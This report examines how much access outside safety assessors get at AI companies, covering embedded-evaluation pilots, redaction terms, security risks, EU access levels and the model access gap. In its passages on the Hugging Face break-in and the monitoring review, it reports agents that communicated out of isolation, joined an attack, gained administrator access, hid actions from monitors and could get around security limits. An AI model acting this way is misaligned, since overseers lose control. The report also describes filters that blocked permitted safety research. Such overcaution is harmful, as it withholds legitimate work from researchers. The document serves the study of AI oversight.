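OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also can't freely publish what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from server logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions,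 but it can't tell readers that the missing information is about a monitor.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe the conditions and limits of the work as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement. Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI will decide. The final report will list what Transluce requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. OpenAI also has to approve each team member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies the devices and workspace.

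If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also gets Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

The restriction on unreleased models may matter more than the redactions. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about that model. Apollo argues that some of the most severe failures may arise while a model is used only internally. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in the internal model, the public won't learn of it, though the board's committee will.

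### How far this falls short of an employee's access

In October METR had published a proposal for assessing alignment. According to Mother Jones, METR wanted outside experimenters to have "codebase and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee studying similar questions" would have, including training code and the company's simulation tools. It also proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. Within the one training run, METR can set its own priorities and adjust its experiments as it goes. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring is agreed only in outline.

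Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks access to employees matters because they tell outsiders what those outsiders are missing. An assessor limited to approved contacts and documents can check what it already knows to ask about, but it is much less likely to find a problem that nobody has mentioned.

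The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four choices credible and the work valuable, but says the terms don't meet Altman's promise. He notes that none of the assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also doubts that Goodfire's work is very different from a contractor's. Transluce agrees that its own terms fall short, and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

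The sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed the three for improperly sharing information during outside safety work. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they could make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

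OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they hear informally.

OpenAI's caution is understandable. Its employees see a great deal but can publish very little without permission, while assessors are there to publish. If a company gave outsiders everything an employee sees, it would want more control over their reports. Still, Altman promised "employee-like access", and the November terms fall well short of that.

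Anthropic made the pledge first, and it already had working relationships with two of the same groups. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September, ten days after Amodei's pledge. METR accepts no payment for such work, though Anthropic and other companies have given it access and free use of their models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined in February to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which shows that it has some independence. But these assessments were of particular models, so they are weak evidence of whether outsiders have the access to the company that Amodei promised.

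### The investigation after the Hugging Face break-in

An earlier investigation gives some idea of what outsiders can achieve on such terms. After the break-in, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigate on site for two days. It then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

They found out a good deal in that time. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The group also reports that around 700 of them joined the attack and that the agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems. METR's August report concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI had first said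 that they were after the test's solutions.

The three assessors had far too much material to read themselves. If they all worked eight hours on each of the six days, they had 144 hours on site between them, or about seven seconds for each of the 70,000 messages and files. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which in their words had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said that good methods for overseeing many agents working together don't yet exist.

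The investigation's numbers are probably more reliable than its account of the agents' aims, since software can count messages but judging motives requires careful reading. More time would help, and Apollo's six people will have roughly 500 working days between them, compared with at most 18 for the three investigators.

METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to a separate review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only with an escort and on devices that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found that OpenAI's Codex agents, which write software, might get around security limits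 and act with all of a user's permissions.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't reveal on their own what it had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its safeguards in use, but the two groups said they hadn't verified this. The November terms are better, at least on publication, because Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affect their conclusions.

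Neither set of findings could have come from studying a downloaded model. A researcher with the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol could not use them to find gaps in OpenAI's monitoring or learn what its agents did in July. Other researchers could repeat the tests on DeepSeek's R1, but they cannot repeat this work. If METR and OpenAI disagree about the monitoring system, outsiders have only the summary to judge by.

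In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over documents, whereas assessors depend on what the company agrees to show them. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

### The security case for limits

AI companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. The concern is reasonable because the same few organisations assess several companies. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

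Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, give the most systematic account of such risks. They work with the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and Google supported the project. They consulted 39 experts from AI companies, testing organisations, government and elsewhere, and sorted the dangers into seven categories:

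- theft of the model itself
- reconstruction of its abilities from its answers
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of confidential material
- stolen login credentials
- access that continues after an assessment has ended

They then rate each danger for six types of access, from sending prompts to using the developer's computing infrastructure. The ratings are meant to let a company choose protections that fit the type of access rather than refuse it. For example, an account that expires on a fixed date deals with the last danger on the list without hindering the assessor. It does little against the second, for which a company might limit the number of queries or watch for bulk collection.

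Outside testers have also had security problems, and OpenAI describes two from July 2026 that involved its models. The UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during its tests, stopped them and contained the activity within about an hour. At the security company Irregular, a configuration mistake gave models access to the public internet during a hacking exercise, although the models had been told they had none. These incidents support OpenAI's decision to keep assessors on its own premises and devices, but they don't justify keeping assessors out, since the July attack on Hugging Face came from a test that OpenAI ran itself.

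### The EU's rule and three levels of access

Companies that develop general-purpose AI can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to give the teams that evaluate a model adequate access, information and time. Where appropriate, this includes access to a version with minimal safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model. They also agree to weigh the security risks of this access and protect against them.

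Refusals can hide what a model knows, as they did in the science test on Claude Fable 5, so testers need a version without them. For an assessment in June, OpenAI gave METR (2026) both the final form of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, and let it read the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it was published.

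The Code does not precisely define "appropriate" and allows for best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues therefore proposed three access levels in January 2026, one for each. The tests in the last column are examples.

| Level | What the tester gets | When it might be enough | A possible test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 (best practice) | Prompts and answers, with minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model | Ask an updated chatbot the dangerous questions that its predecessor refused |
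| AL2 (state of the art) | Some internal readings, such as log probabilities, and substantial information | A large jump in ability | Read how likely the model is to choose each answer in a virology exam |
| AL3 (more innovative) | Full access to the internals, including fine-tuning, with comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result | Fine-tune the model on the developer's machines to see whether a suppressed ability returns |

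The difference between the first two levels is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model picks the right answer to an exam question 30% of the time. A tester with AL1 access has to estimate this by asking repeatedly, and after 100 attempts the typical error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points. With AL2 access, the tester can read the 30% from a single request, provided that the model answers without reasoning first.

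Actual arrangements don't fit neatly into one access level. Charnock and colleagues class helpful-only versions and written reasoning as black-box access, so METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol itself was no deeper than AL1. But OpenAI also answered METR's questions about its key safety claims. Apollo's pilot has a similar mix on a larger scale. It relies mostly on querying models but also has access to training data, code and rewards. Of the four assessors, only Goodfire mainly studies model internals.

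This may be a sensible mix. In the experiments with planted flaws, auditors usually found more with varied prompts than with internal tools, and knowing how the company used its model helped them choose their prompts. The pilots are also much longer than earlier tests. Apollo had a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and now has four months, while the longest category that Charnock and colleagues describe starts at 20 working days.

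### Who can use the restricted models

Anthropic gives vetted partners access to its Mythos models through a programme called Project Glasswing. In June the company said that a successful attack on the code of any of these partners could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

This is a sensible way to decide who most needs help with defence, but it leaves out most researchers. A university group that studies deception in AI doesn't maintain software for 100 million people, however good its security is. Partners also receive Mythos as a tool for finding flaws in their own code. Someone studying the model itself would need other abilities, such as being able to fine-tune it, access its internals, or write the start of its answers.

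Outside organisations that do security work can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. When safety researchers discussed these programmes in June, they knew of no equivalent for Anthropic's limits on AI research. Some had already run into those limits. One said Fable 5 blocked anything involving pretraining, even on toy models. Another, whose group studies how to control untrustworthy AI agents, had serious trouble with the cyber filters. A third had spent about two million tokens on small models such as Pythia without being blocked, but had deliberately used neutral wording. These few accounts from the first weeks of a new model show that the filters hindered some safety research, but they don't show how often.

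### The model access gap

Some safety researchers expect the difference between company staff and everyone else to grow, and call it the model access gap. Their argument starts from the fact that much of the work on making AI safe happens outside the companies. If AI systems come to do a large part of research, whoever has the better system will get much more done. They see five ways in which outsiders could fall behind:

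1. A company may never release its best model.
2. It may release the model months after its own staff start using it.
3. Safeguards may weaken the public version.
4. Outsiders may be unable to pay for as much use as employees get.
5. Employees may be able to fine-tune the model for their own work.

The second mechanism has the most striking numbers, which come from a forecasting model by the group AI Futures. It projects that in February 2029 the best AI will make software research 84 times as fast, while outsiders whose AI is three months behind will work 9 times as fast and those six months behind 3.3 times. Today's delays matter far less because successive models differ less. The researchers who use these figures think the figures overstate the gap between insiders and outsiders, since outside groups do a lot of work that AI speeds up less than programming. The figures also depend on a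 forecast of extremely fast progress. If progress is slower, a delay of a few months would matter much less.

Critics doubt the first mechanism most. In June one proponent thought it plausible that the models then available would be the last to be widely released to the public. Critics objected that AI companies need to sell better models to keep their revenue growing. The reply was that companies could rely on income from existing models for a while, show new ones privately to investors, or get money from governments. Since then Anthropic has released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 to the public, which counts against the prediction in its strongest form. But both come with classifiers that restrict AI research, so the third mechanism looks more serious than it did.

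A more hopeful argument is that companies' own security needs will make it safer to admit outside assessors. As models become more dangerous, companies will want to rely less on trusting every employee, so they will build internal systems that stay safe even if someone with access is hostile. Letting in outsiders would then add little risk, especially if they were far fewer than the staff. This is plausible for fine-tuning and similar services, but a company that could admit outsiders safely could still keep them out for commercial reasons.

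Others aren't sure that wide access is good in itself. One view is that closing the best models to the public could be a step towards a pause in AI development, as long as safety organisations keep their access. The difficulty is deciding who counts as a safety organisation and how one could prepare for access. One proponent of equal access had expected security to be the main obstacle. That changed when Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners for the importance of their software, which meant that an outside group that had spent its money on better security would not have received Mythos.

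The embedded assessors do little to close this gap. Transluce will have access to at least one unreleased OpenAI model for six weeks to judge OpenAI's tests. A group that wants to develop a better test needs a strong model for its own experiments, and for much longer.
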